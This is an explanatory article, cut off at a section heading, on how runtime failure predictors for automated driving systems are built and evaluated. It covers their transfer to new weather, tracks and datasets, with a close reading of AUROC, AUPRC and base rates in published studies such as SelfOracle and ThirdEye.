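# How well driving failure predictors transfer to new routes, new weather and physical vehicles

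## What is a driving failure predictor, and how can its transfer be tested?

A driving failure predictor is a program that runs beside an automated driving system and checks for signs that the system is about to leave the road, hit something or misread the scene. It outputs a warning so that a human driver can take over or the vehicle can slow down and stop. Researchers also use the names runtime monitor, misbehaviour predictor and introspective system for roughly the same thing.

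Driving failure predictors exist because the neural networks in automated vehicles can be wrong without any outward sign. A network trained only on sunny roads still outputs a steering angle in a snowstorm, and nothing about the angle shows that it may be unreliable. Engineers cannot test every road in every kind of weather beforehand, so they add a second program that continuously estimates how likely the network is to fail.

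Researchers tune most predictors in one setting, such as a simulator with a few tracks or a single collection of recorded drives, where they can collect failures easily and without anyone getting hurt. But the warnings matter most in conditions the predictor wasn't tuned for, such as bad weather, an unfamiliar city or a physical car. Researchers have to test whether the changes that make the driving worse also make failure prediction worse, and they can easily get the wrong answer, mostly because of what they count and how they count it.

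### The driving policy and its failures

A driving policy is the learned system that turns sensor input into steering and speed. Some policies are chains of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, while others are a single network that turns camera images directly into steering angles. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) studies the single-network type on its most basic task, keeping a car in its lane. The policy it uses is DAVE-2, an NVIDIA design that learns by imitation from camera images paired with a human driver's steering.

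Failure is easier to define for the whole car than for a single output. Nobody knows the correct steering angle for a new scene, and a slightly wrong angle may do no harm if the next one corrects it. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) therefore ignores individual angles and counts collisions and departures from the track, which a simulator can log exactly.

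Recordings of human driving contain few crashes or none, so researchers who use them need another definition of failure. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) count a moment as a failure when the policy's speed or steering angle differs from the human driver's by more than a fixed tolerance. For a driving system's perception component, the typical failure is a missed object. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) score an object detector on each image using mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure that drops for missed objects, false detections and badly placed bounding boxes. They label the lowest-scoring images as failures.

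The measured failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) applied several definitions to the same driving by one planner, VAD, on one public dataset. When failure meant an average deviation of more than two metres from the human driver's path, or a collision that the human driver avoided, 31.4% of the images counted as failures. When it meant a planned path that passed within one metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian, 12.8% did.

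A warning at the moment of impact is useless, so the label must indicate whether a failure is coming. Hecker and colleagues predict whether a failure will occur within the next two seconds. Stocco and Calzana are stricter and require the alarm to come within a window of about three seconds that ends at least four seconds before the crash.

### A score and a threshold

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that maps the system's recent signals to a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means a greater risk of collision within a set time (three seconds in the paper's experiments). Most predictors fit this definition, although some produce scores with no upper limit. The predictor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

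The score ranks moments from safest to most dangerous, and the threshold sets the score at which alarms begin. A change of setting can make one unreliable without affecting the other. For example, if fog added the same amount to every score, the ranking would stay the same, but every score might then be above the threshold, so that the alarm sounded constantly.

Developers often set the threshold using nominal conditions, meaning the ordinary conditions on which the policy was trained and in which it drives without failing. Because they don't know what failures will occur, they can only choose in advance how often the alarm should go off during normal driving. Stocco and Calzana collect scores from normal driving, fit a gamma distribution to them (a skewed curve for positive values) and place the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal scores, such as 5% or 1%, should lie above it.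 That percentage is not guaranteed to hold outside nominal conditions.

Three kinds of score are common. The first, reconstruction error, comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Developers train the autoencoder on images from nominal driving. The score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the reconstruction. It is low for familiar roads and high for snow, because the training images contained no snow. The score measures how unusual an image is without using the driving policy, on the assumption that unusual images and bad driving go together. Grewal and colleagues' main criticism of the method is that the autoencoder's only link to the policy is the set of training images they share.

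Predictive uncertainty comes from inside the policy. It is the spread of the policy's outputs over repeated or varied passes on the same image. The best-known recipe is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, put on a theoretical footing. Dropout is a training technique: at each training step the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, which stops the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Engineers normally disable dropout once training ends, so that one image always gives one steering angle. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on:

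1. Feed the camera image to the policy with a random selection of units switched off, and record the steering angle y₁.
2. Draw a new random selection and run the same image again, until there are T angles y₁ to y_T.
3. Take their mean, μ = (y₁ + … + y_T) / T, as the steering command.
4. Take their variance, ((y₁ − μ)² + … + (y_T − μ)²) / T, as the risk score, and compare it with the threshold.

In an invented example, five passes on a familiar bend give steering angles of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees, while five on a bend under snow give −6, 1, 9, 4 and 2 degrees. Both sets average 2 degrees, so the car would steer identically, but the variance is 0.004 in the first case and 23.6 in the second.

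Gal and Ghahramani argue that this spread can be read as uncertainty because training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference. Each thinned-out network stands for one setting of the weights that is plausible given the training data. Where the data determine the answer, the thinned networks give similar outputs, and elsewhere their outputs can differ. They can also all give the same wrong answer, in which case the score stays low. The engineer chooses the number of passes and the share of units to drop, and needs access to the network itself. Grewal and colleagues, for example, had to insert dropout layers between all the layers of DAVE-2. They also tested deep ensembles, which produce a similar spread by training several copies of the policy from different random starting points and running all of them on each image. Ensembles leave the policy's design unchanged but require more training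 and memory.

A classifier trained on the system's past errors predicts failure more directly. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built an early one for a drone that flew through dense forest with a single forward camera. They used a more reliable stereo camera to measure how often the drone's vision system misjudged whether a candidate flight path was clear, then trained a second model to predict that error rate from the images. When the second model's score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and flew emergency manoeuvres for three seconds.

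Hecker and colleagues did the equivalent for cars, splitting about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the policy on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. The second part is necessary because a policy makes unrealistically few errors on its training data, so a predictor that learned from those errors would underestimate how often the policy fails. Rahman and colleagues split their images for the same reason.

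This third kind of score can flag scenes that are familiar but still difficult, such as a busy junction, which reconstruction error would not be expected to flag. However, it requires collecting failures first, and the trained predictor is specific to one driving policy. Hecker and colleagues explicitly do not claim to predict failures for other driving models, only that one could repeat the training for them.

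### What changes, and what is carried over

A predictor's source setting is the conditions in which developers tune it, and its target setting is the different conditions in which people then use it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data from the two settings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) attributes such shifts to hardware or software faults (a blurred camera, a loose mounting), the environment (more fog than the designers expected) and biased sampling, since some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record.

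It is useful to group the shifts a failure predictor faces by what a tester changes. The appearance can change while the road and car stay the same, as with rain or nightfall. The place can change to a new track, city or dataset, and a new dataset usually brings a different camera too. The platform, meaning the vehicle itself, can also change, most drastically from a simulated car to a physical one. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular vehicle and its track, and the reality gap is the difference between what a driving system does in simulation and what it does on the physical vehicle. Small physical cars, such as the Donkey Car, a hobby-sized self-driving kit with a simulated counterpart, make this gap affordable to study.

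A platform change differs from a change in weather because it alters the relation between an image and failure. Hodge and colleagues describe a common type of shift, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. Bad weather comes reasonably close to this if the car and policy stay the same, because hard images become more common but a given image is as hard as before. On another vehicle, the same image and steering command that keep a simulated car on the track can send a physical one off it, because the physical car responds differently. Even a predictor that was perfect in the source setting could therefore be wrong in the target setting.

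Transfer tests also differ in which parts they keep. A tester can keep the policy, the score and the threshold, or keep some of them and replace the rest. All of these combinations are called "transfer", but a good result for one is weak evidence that another will work.

The result depends most on whether the tester freezes or retrains the driving policy. A frozen policy will usually drive worse in the target setting. Snow, for example, then raises both an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the number of failures, so a score that detects only snow will look like a decent failure predictor. A policy retrained on snowy roads may drive there without failing. An autoencoder trained without snow images would still produce high errors, and all of its alarms would then be false. The retrained policy's uncertainty scores may also lie on a different scale, which would make the old threshold meaningless.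 A classifier trained on past errors would still flag the situations where the old policy tended to fail.

An experiment with a frozen policy tests whether the alarm works when the car leaves familiar conditions, while an experiment with a retrained policy tests whether the alarm can be reused after the policy has been retrained. Rahman and colleagues ran the frozen version, moving the detector and alarm to the new dataset together, so a company that retrains its policy for every new city could not rely on their result.

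### Counting hits and false alarms

Once the threshold is fixed, two rates describe the alarm's performance. The detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of failing cases in which the alarm goes off, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it goes off. The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, and it depends on the setting, not the predictor.

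Ranking power is how well the score puts failing moments above safe ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold slides from strict to lax. AUROC has a simple reading as the probability that a random failing case scores higher than a random safe one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

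AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

where FPR(t) is the false alarm rate at threshold t and the average E runs over the scores of the failing cases. In words: set the threshold at the score of each failing case in turn, note the false alarm rate each time, average, and subtract from one. The base rate does not appear.

It does appear in the other popular measure, AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. McDermott and colleagues' formula for it is

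AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) · E[FPR(t) / A(t)],

where b is the base rate and A(t) is the share of all cases, failing or safe, that score above t. When failures become more common, (1 − b) shrinks and A(t) generally grows, so AUPRC rises even if the predictor stays exactly as it was. A useless score has an AUPRC of about b. For AUROC the useless value is 0.5 in every setting.

Advani and colleagues' figures for VAD show how badly this can mislead. A novelty score on the front-camera images had an AUROC of 0.500, which is pure chance, on the definition under which 31.4% of images failed. Its AUPRC was 0.312. A trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.705 on the one-metre clearance definition, with its 12.8% base rate, and an AUPRC of only 0.226. By AUPRC the coin flip wins. (The same comparison is a warning about novelty scores in general. On the first definition, a classifier that read the planner's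 internal signals reached an AUROC of 0.844, so the failures were predictable. They just had little to do with how unusual the image was.)

Many machine-learning papers recommend AUPRC when failures are rare. McDermott and colleagues argue that this advice is wrong as a general rule, and that the measures differ in how they weight mistakes, with AUPRC giving more weight to misplaced cases near the top of the ranking. That can be what a developer wants when false alarms are a serious concern. For comparisons across settings, AUPRC's dependence on the base rate is a bigger problem than how it weights mistakes. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) notes that a different base rate can change which of several classifiers scores highest on AUPRC.

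### One predictor, two base rates

Take a predictor with a detection rate of 0.77 and a false alarm rate of 0.119. These are the overall rates of the best-known reconstruction-error predictor, Stocco and Calzana's SelfOracle, on simulated drives through bad weather and changing light. With detection rate d, false alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

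The predictor could be used in one setting where the policy drives well and fails in 2% of cases, and in another where it drives poorly and fails in 20%.

| Per 1,000 cases | 2% are failures | 20% are failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failing cases | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alarms (77% of failing cases) | 15.4 | 154 |
| Safe cases | 980 | 800 |
| False alarms (11.9% of safe cases) | 116.6 | 95.2 |
| All alarms | 132 | 249.2 |
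| Share of alarms that are correct | about 12% | about 62% |

The predictor's precision is five times as high where the policy is worse, even though the predictor has not changed. Judging transfer by precision would therefore wrongly suggest that failure prediction improves in difficult conditions.

The effect also appears in real data. Stocco and Calzana ran one autoencoder-based predictor alongside several policies, including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. The predictor did better with Chauffeur on every measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, with an AUROC of 0.951 against 0.902, a detection rate of 0.81 against 0.76, and a false alarm rate of 0.096 against 0.134. Yet only 20% of its alarms were correct with Chauffeur, against 33% with DAVE-2, and its AUPRC was also lower, at 0.242 against 0.354. This is because Chauffeur failed less often. Failures made up about 2.9% of the counted windows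 for Chauffeur and 7.9% for DAVE-2.

AUPRC and AUROC can move in opposite directions when a failure predictor is transferred. Rahman and colleagues trained a detector and its alarm on BDD, a collection of American driving videos, and then tested both on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. With the smaller of their two networks, the detector's accuracy fell from 0.331 to 0.200. The alarm's AUPRC rose from 0.633 to 0.790, while its AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.696. The AUROC is the measure to trust here, because the alarm had become worse at telling bad images from good ones. The AUPRC probably rose because bad images were much more common in KITTI.

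For simplicity, the worked example holds d and f constant while b changes, as would happen if the new setting contained more failures of the same kind. Real shifts usually bring new kinds of failure, and safe scenes that look odd, so d and f change too. A transfer test should measure how much they change, which cannot be determined from precision or AUPRC alone.

### What a sound transfer test has to report

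A transfer test therefore needs, for each setting, the AUROC, the base rate, and the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold fixed in the source setting.

AUROC should be computed separately for each setting, because a pooled AUROC also reflects differences in failure rate between settings. A score that identifies only which setting a case came from is no better than chance within either setting. On an equal mix of cases from the two settings in the table, its AUROC is about 0.73, because most failures come from the harder setting. Advani and colleagues found a similar effect when they defined failure as a planned heading more than ten degrees off the human driver's. Monitors reached an AUROC of up to 0.925, but the navigation command alone (turn or go straight) reached 0.795, because heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Within strongly curved stretches,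 all the monitors were near chance. Pooling sunny and snowy drives could inflate AUROC in the same way.

Both rates must be measured at the threshold chosen in the source setting, because that is the threshold the car would have when it enters the new setting. Picking the best threshold afterwards relies on knowing the target setting's failures, which no deployed system does. Cheng and colleagues follow the proper procedure within one setting. They choose thresholds on validation data, aiming for false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, and apply them unchanged to test data. For their highway scenario, the published precision and detection rate imply that the 5% threshold produced false alarms on about 7% of the safe frames, even though the setting had not changed. A change of one or two percentage points in the false alarm rate after a transfer is therefore weak evidence that the transfer did harm.

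Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate is much use without the other. When Rahman and colleagues moved their alarm from BDD to KITTI, the share of bad images it caught rose from 55.4% to 79.3%, but they give no accompanying false alarm rate. Since AUROC fell, the alarm most likely went off more often for good and bad images alike.

A reader who knows the base rate can correct for it. Cheng and colleagues report that 3.8% of the test frames in their highway scenario preceded a collision, against 15.3% at an unprotected intersection. At the 5% threshold, 22% of their predictor's frame-level alarms were correct on the highway and 71% at the intersection. Recalculating the intersection figure with the highway's base rate lowers it from 71% to about 35%. Most of the gap therefore came from how often collisions happened, and the rest from differences in the predictor's performance.

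The unit of counting also has to stay the same, because the base rate depends on it. In that highway scenario, 3.8% of frames were dangerous, but 33% of whole drives ended in a collision. Counting whole drives is also more lenient, because an alarm on a safe frame can count as detecting a collision. One of the rule-based monitors that Cheng and colleagues tested was credited with detecting 3 of 25 highway collisions, although all its alarms in those drives fell on safe frames.

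Together, these measures help identify what needs fixing. If AUROC stays about the same in the target setting but the false alarm rate jumps, the score still works and the threshold needs to be reset. Some data from ordinary driving in the new setting may be enough to do this, though *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that no single threshold is ideal at every base rate. If AUROC falls towards 0.5, moving the threshold only trades missed failures for false alarms, and the predictor needs a different score or new training data.

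## Does an alarm tuned in clear daylight work in rain, snow, fog and darkness?

Weather is the simplest shift to test because a tester can add snow to a virtual track and change nothing else. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested SelfOracle this way. Other researchers have since followed their method and compared new alarms for lane-keeping cars with SelfOracle.

### How SelfOracle sets its threshold

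Stocco, Calzana and colleagues used Udacity's driving simulator, with three closed tracks named Lake, Jungle and Mountain. They drove ten laps of each track by hand in clear daylight and recorded about 125,000 images. They trained three policies (DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) on these images until each could drive several laps of every track without leaving the road. They then trained the failure predictors on daylight images.

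Their main predictor is a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over compressed images instead of one fixed code for each. They also tried three other autoencoders and an LSTM, a network with memory. The LSTM predicts the current image from the preceding ones, and its score is the prediction error.

To turn daylight errors into a threshold, they assume that the error at each pixel follows a bell curve. The sum of the squared errors over an image then roughly follows a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They choose the values that make the recorded errors most probable. For the variational autoencoder on DAVE-2's images they got α = 15 and β = 392, which implies an average error of α/β, or about 0.038. The threshold θ for a chosen false alarm rate ε is

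θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(x) is the share of errors that the fitted curve places at or below x. With these parameters, θ comes to about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%.

A simpler method would be to sort the recorded errors and put the threshold just below the top 5%. The fitted curve also gives thresholds for false alarm rates too low to appear in the data, such as one in ten thousand. But the curve has to be accurate in its upper tail, where there are the fewest recorded errors to check it against.

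A single odd frame can push the error above the threshold θ without affecting the driving. SelfOracle therefore averages the last few errors before comparing them with θ.

### What happened in 72 simulated drives

The researchers ran each of the three policies on each of the three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap drives. The conditions were ordinary daylight, a day–night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day–night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The light and the weather varied smoothly between their mildest and most severe levels over 60 seconds, and the heaviest rain had a hundred times as many particles as the lightest. The researchers did not change the policies, predictors or thresholds.

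These are the results at the 5% setting, pooled over the three policies. DeepRoad is a rival tool described below.

| Predictor | AUROC | False alarms in daylight | False alarms in bad weather or changing light | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77.0% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 5.2% | 10.6% | 72.4% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 4.5% | 6.1% | 55.9% |
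| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 0% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 5.4% | 9.7% | 32.7% |

In daylight, the variational autoencoder's threshold produced almost exactly the intended false alarm rate, but that rate rose by a factor of about 2.6 in the new conditions. (The paper's introduction gives a 1% daylight false alarm rate alongside the 77% detection rate, but its results give 4.6%.) With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the actual rate rose from 0.2% in daylight to 5.2% in the new conditions, where the predictor detected 56% of failures.

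So the stricter threshold drifted much further in relative terms, by a factor of more than 20. We would expect this if bad weather raises most errors, because so few daylight errors exceed a very high threshold that even a modest rise multiplies the number that do. The rarer the false alarms a developer promises based on daylight driving, the more likely that promise is to fail in bad weather. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues call the increase moderate, and the rate is only about seven percentage points above the target at the 5% setting and four at the 1% setting.

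The LSTM's score seems to have remained useful in the new weather, with an AUROC nearly as high as the variational autoencoder's, but the LSTM detected less than a tenth of the failures. Its threshold was already too high in daylight, where it raised no false alarms instead of the expected 5%, so the missed failures are at least partly due to the gamma fit. Checking the false alarm rate on ordinary daylight driving would have exposed the problem, and lowering the threshold until that rate reached 5% would probably have caught many more failures.

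The convolutional autoencoder had a lower false alarm rate in bad weather than in daylight, so its errors must have fallen in at least some of the new conditions. Unfamiliar images therefore do not always produce larger errors, perhaps because fog and darkness hide the details that are hardest to reconstruct.

DeepRoad checks whether an image resembles the training data. It extracts features with VGG19, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, reduces them to three numbers per image and measures the distance to the nearest training images. DeepRoad's developers had not published their code, so SelfOracle tested a reimplementation, which detected fewer than half as many failures as the variational autoencoder at a similar false alarm rate.

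### Why the false alarm rate is probably too low

The 11.9% figure probably understates how often the alarm sounded during safe driving. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues divide each drive into windows of about three seconds. They assume that the first alarm hands control to a human or a recovery system, so they count only the first in a run of consecutive false alarms.

At the 1% setting, the convolutional autoencoder never raised an alarm, so its count includes all 16,242 safe windows from the drives in bad weather and changing light. The variational autoencoder's count at the 5% setting includes only 8,649. If the missing 7,593 were all continuing false alarms, as the rule implies, the alarm was sounding in about 53% of the safe windows. The same calculation gives 31% for the variational autoencoder at the 1% setting and 28% for DeepRoad at the 5% setting, where DeepRoad detected only 33%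 of failures. For daylight driving, the paper gives a window count only for the LSTM (23,728 safe windows, with no false alarms), so the other predictors' daylight rates can't be corrected in the same way.

Counting only the first alarm is a reasonable way to estimate how many times a driver would have to take over. But nobody took over in these drives, and a driver who returned control to the car in the same snowstorm could expect another alarm immediately.

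The rule probably inflates the AUROC too. An alarm that detects 77% of failures and sounds in 53% of safe windows can have an AUROC of at most about 0.88 (1 − 0.53 × 0.23). The published AUROC is 0.924, so it most likely comes from the reduced set of windows.

### Does the alarm detect the failure or the weather?

The policies had trained only in clear daylight and presumably failed mostly in the worst weather, so a score that measured only how bad the weather was might have had a high AUROC. Pooling mild and severe weather favours any score that rises as the weather gets worse.

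Stocco, Calzana and colleagues raise a similar concern about how early the warnings come. They expected prediction to get much harder further ahead of a crash, but AUPRC fell only slightly at six seconds. They warn that the small drop may be partly due to the design of the tracks, where the injected weather builds up continuously and smoothly. Six seconds is a tenth of the weather cycle, so conditions six seconds before a crash are usually almost as bad as at the crash. An alarm that responded only to the weather would therefore appear to predict the crash well in advance.

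The differences between policies fit the same explanation. The autoencoder takes no input from the policy, yet at the 1% setting it detected 67% of Chauffeur's failures, against 55% of DAVE-2's and 51% of Epoch's. Chauffeur failed least often, so it presumably took worse weather to make it fail, and worse weather produces larger reconstruction errors.

An alarm that only detects weather can still be useful, because a car whose policy was trained only in sunshine should stop in heavy snow. It is less useful in light rain, where the car usually drives safely and the driver needs to know which bend it will fail on. A tester could check whether an alarm predicts these failures by holding the weather at one level and comparing the scores before failures with those during safe driving. The SelfOracle study does not include this comparison.

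### Attention maps and uncertainty scores

Two later studies tried scores that depend on a driving network and not only on the image. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used attention maps, which show how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly. It averages the maps from 20 copies of the image with random noise added. One of its two best-performing scores measures how much the map changes between frames, on the idea that attention stays on the road edges when the policy is confident and shifts around when it is uncertain. The threshold again comes from a gamma distribution fitted to normal driving.

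They tested DAVE-2 on three sets of drives:

- 21 laps in severe conditions taken from the SelfOracle study, most of them with dark skies as well as rain, snow or fog.
- 30 laps in milder conditions, with rain, fog or snow at ten set intensities under ordinary light.
- 20 laps in sunshine by deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2, for example ones trained on wrongly labelled data.

ThirdEye detected 100% of failures in the severe conditions and 96% in the milder ones, against 87% and 98% for SelfOracle. The paper nevertheless claims a 142% advantage in severe conditions. It uses a measure called F3, which combines precision P and detection rate R but gives more weight to detection:

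F3 = 10·P·R / (9·P + R).

The published F3 scores are 80 for ThirdEye and 33 for SelfOracle. But SelfOracle's published precision of 23% and detection rate of 87% give an F3 of about 68, so the 33 looks like an error. Against 68, ThirdEye's score is less than 20% higher.

Grewal and colleagues then used the same three sets of drives to compare both tools with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. The table gives detection rate and precision, averaged over one, two and three seconds before each failure.

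| Predictor | Severe weather and darkness | Milder weather | Damaged policy in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

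Ensembles perform best overall, and the small one takes 2.5 milliseconds per image, against 12.8 for SelfOracle. SelfOracle's weak result in the last column is to be expected, because its score responds mainly to unusual images and a damaged policy can fail on an ordinary sunny road. In one such failure that Stocco and colleagues examined, the car missed a bend and SelfOracle's error passed the threshold only after the car had left the track.

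However, the ranking of the two older tools isn't stable. In severe conditions SelfOracle now has an F3 of 92 and ThirdEye 66, whereas ThirdEye scored higher in the earlier result on the same drives. Grewal and colleagues say both tools' scores changed because they measured the time windows before each failure differently. They also tried five thresholds and reported each method at the one that worked best, which no deployed car could do. The ThirdEye study used the 5% setting for everything.

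The precision figures raise a more serious doubt, because both studies report counting false alarms in ordinary sunny drives but also report measuring precision in the abnormal conditions. If they counted false alarms only in sunny drives, the 50-network ensemble's perfect precision in severe weather means only that it raised no false alarms in sunshine. It could have sounded throughout every safe stretch of snow and still scored perfectly. In the original study, SelfOracle's false alarms at the 1% setting were more than 20 times as frequent in the altered conditions as in daylight.

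Detection rates at different warning times are more informative than the averages. In severe conditions, the 50-network ensemble detected every failure at one, two and three seconds' notice, as would an alarm that sounded throughout the bad weather. In the milder set of conditions, its detection rate was 100% at one and two seconds but 70% at three. SelfOracle's fell from 98% at one second to 62% at three, and Monte Carlo dropout's from 100% to 63%. This drop suggests that in mild weather the scores respond to something about the failure itself. The car may already have started to drift, giving the camera an unusual view of the road edge, in which case the alarm is detecting a failure that has begun.

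The uncertainty scores also come from different networks than the one that failed. The drives were recordings from earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues had to train new copies of DAVE-2 to obtain the scores. An ensemble's score therefore measures how much the new copies' outputs differ on images recorded while another network was driving. This makes the good results with damaged policies more surprising, since the new copies were undamaged. The study also doesn't show how well a policy's own uncertainty predicts its failures.

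### Real bad weather

Simulated weather may be easier to detect than real weather. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) builds novelty detectors from existing large vision models trained on broad collections of images. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second model learns which lists are typical of clear-weather driving. A new image gets a high novelty score if its list is improbable.

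The real-weather test used images from *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The training data included ACDC's clear-weather images, which makes it less likely that the detectors were just responding to a change of dataset. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 5% of clear images, the detector the researchers rated best overall missed 2% of night images, 4% of snow, 8% of fog and 35% of rain. Another detector missed fewer rain images (22%) but more night images (23%).

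The best overall detector missed none of the images with artificial rain. Keser and colleagues point out that these images show drops on the camera lens, while ACDC's show only a rainy scene. The same detector caught all of the thick artificial fog but missed 36% of the thin fog, so the strength of the effect also mattered. High detection rates in a simulator with heavy, clearly visible rain are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on an ordinary wet day.

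These tests check whether a detector responds to the weather, which is easier than predicting a driving failure. Keser and colleagues found that a perception network made more mistakes on images with higher novelty scores, but they tested this on Indian roads, not in bad weather.

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, looked at the network's own confidence. They took perception networks that label every pixel of a street scene, trained them on mostly fair-weather images from European cities and tested them on ACDC's adverse conditions. Relative to the best fair-weather results, labelling errors roughly doubled for recent networks and tripled for older ones. Calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right, rose by a factor of about 40 for all of them. Adjusting the confidence on fair-weather images beforehand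 reduced the problem only slightly. If an alarm sounds whenever confidence drops below, say, 80%, that number means something quite different in fog.

The weather also changed which networks were best at flagging their own mistakes. An older design did better than the recent ones in fair weather but worse under strong shifts, so a developer who compared them only on fair-weather data would have picked the wrong one for a storm. Other differences between the two datasets could explain part of this, since de Jorge and colleagues changed the dataset and the weather together.

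None of these real-weather results involves a self-driving car leaving the road, and the simulated results come mostly from DAVE-2, a simple lane-keeping design from 2016. Tests of alarms on newer policies in changing weather seem scarce. *Fail2Drive* (2026) puts more capable policies into unfamiliar situations in the CARLA simulator but doesn't test any alarm. The policies tend to keep following the lane when they should stop or wait. On one blocked road, a policy called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. An alarm that mainly detects bad weather would not help with such a crash on a clear day.

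## Does a predictor tuned on one track, city or dataset work in another?

SelfOracle's weather tests all used the three tracks where Stocco and Calzana had recorded its training images. Those images covered every bend in the tests, so the 77% detection rate doesn't show how well SelfOracle would work on another track. An unfamiliar road could produce large reconstruction errors even in sunshine, which would set off the alarm while the policy was driving safely.

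The effect of a change of place is harder to isolate than the effect of simulated weather, because two sets of real driving images usually differ in camera, country, weather and labelling rules. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), a study of uncertainty estimates, uses the American BDD images as its source data and the German KITTI images as one of its sets of shifted test data. Only the car and pedestrian classes have the same definition in both datasets.

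### Moving a detector and its alarm between KITTI and BDD

Rahman and colleagues transferred their frozen detector and its alarm from BDD to KITTI and from KITTI to BDD. The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained to find cars and people. They built one version with a ResNet18 backbone (the part of the network that turns an image into features) and another with the larger ResNet50. For each dataset, they used 60% of the images to train the detector, 20% to train the alarm and 20% for testing. For each image, they recorded the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the backbone's last convolutional layer, where each channel is a small grid of activations. They then trained the alarm, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the detector had failed on that image.

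Once the car is driving, the alarm needs only the internal activations that the detector already computes. In each cell of this table, the first number is the result on the original dataset and the second is for the new one.

| Move | Backbone | Detector accuracy | Alarm's AUROC | Alarm's AUPRC | Bad images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD to KITTI | ResNet18 | 0.331 → 0.200 | 0.820 → 0.696 | 0.633 → 0.790 | 55% → 79% |
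| BDD to KITTI | ResNet50 | 0.499 → 0.259 | 0.795 → 0.587 | 0.595 → 0.822 | 52% → 81% |
| KITTI to BDD | ResNet18 | 0.292 → 0.130 | 0.902 → 0.856 | 0.781 → 0.883 | 59% → 82% |
| KITTI to BDD | ResNet50 | 0.377 → 0.182 | 0.846 → 0.825 | 0.712 → 0.833 | 66% → 79% |

The alarm's AUROC and the detector's accuracy both fell in all four moves, but not in proportion. The detector lost between 40% and 55% of its accuracy each time, while the drop in the alarm's AUROC ranged from 0.021 to 0.208. AUROC fell least for the alarms on the two detectors trained on KITTI, although those detectors lost the most accuracy.

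This may seem surprising, since BDD covers more varied weather and light and should be better preparation for a new place. One possible reason is that a KITTI-trained detector fails in BDD on images that are easy to recognise as difficult. Rahman and colleagues show examples of images the alarm flagged, including night scenes, rain and clutter.

Missing labels are another possible reason. In a later study of KITTI, discussed below, an alarm warned of an error on an image where the detector had correctly found distant vehicles that the labellers had left out. When a BDD-trained detector finds such vehicles in KITTI, its measured accuracy falls, and no alarm could be expected to predict that. Nobody has tested either explanation on these results.

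There is a similar asymmetry in trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where other road users will go. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three forecasting models on either Argoverse 2 or the larger Waymo Open Motion dataset and tested them on the other. All three generalised poorly from the larger dataset to the smaller one, which the researchers call surprising. They did not test failure predictors, but the result is another reason not to assume that a larger source dataset ensures good transfer.

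### Why the alarm seemed to improve

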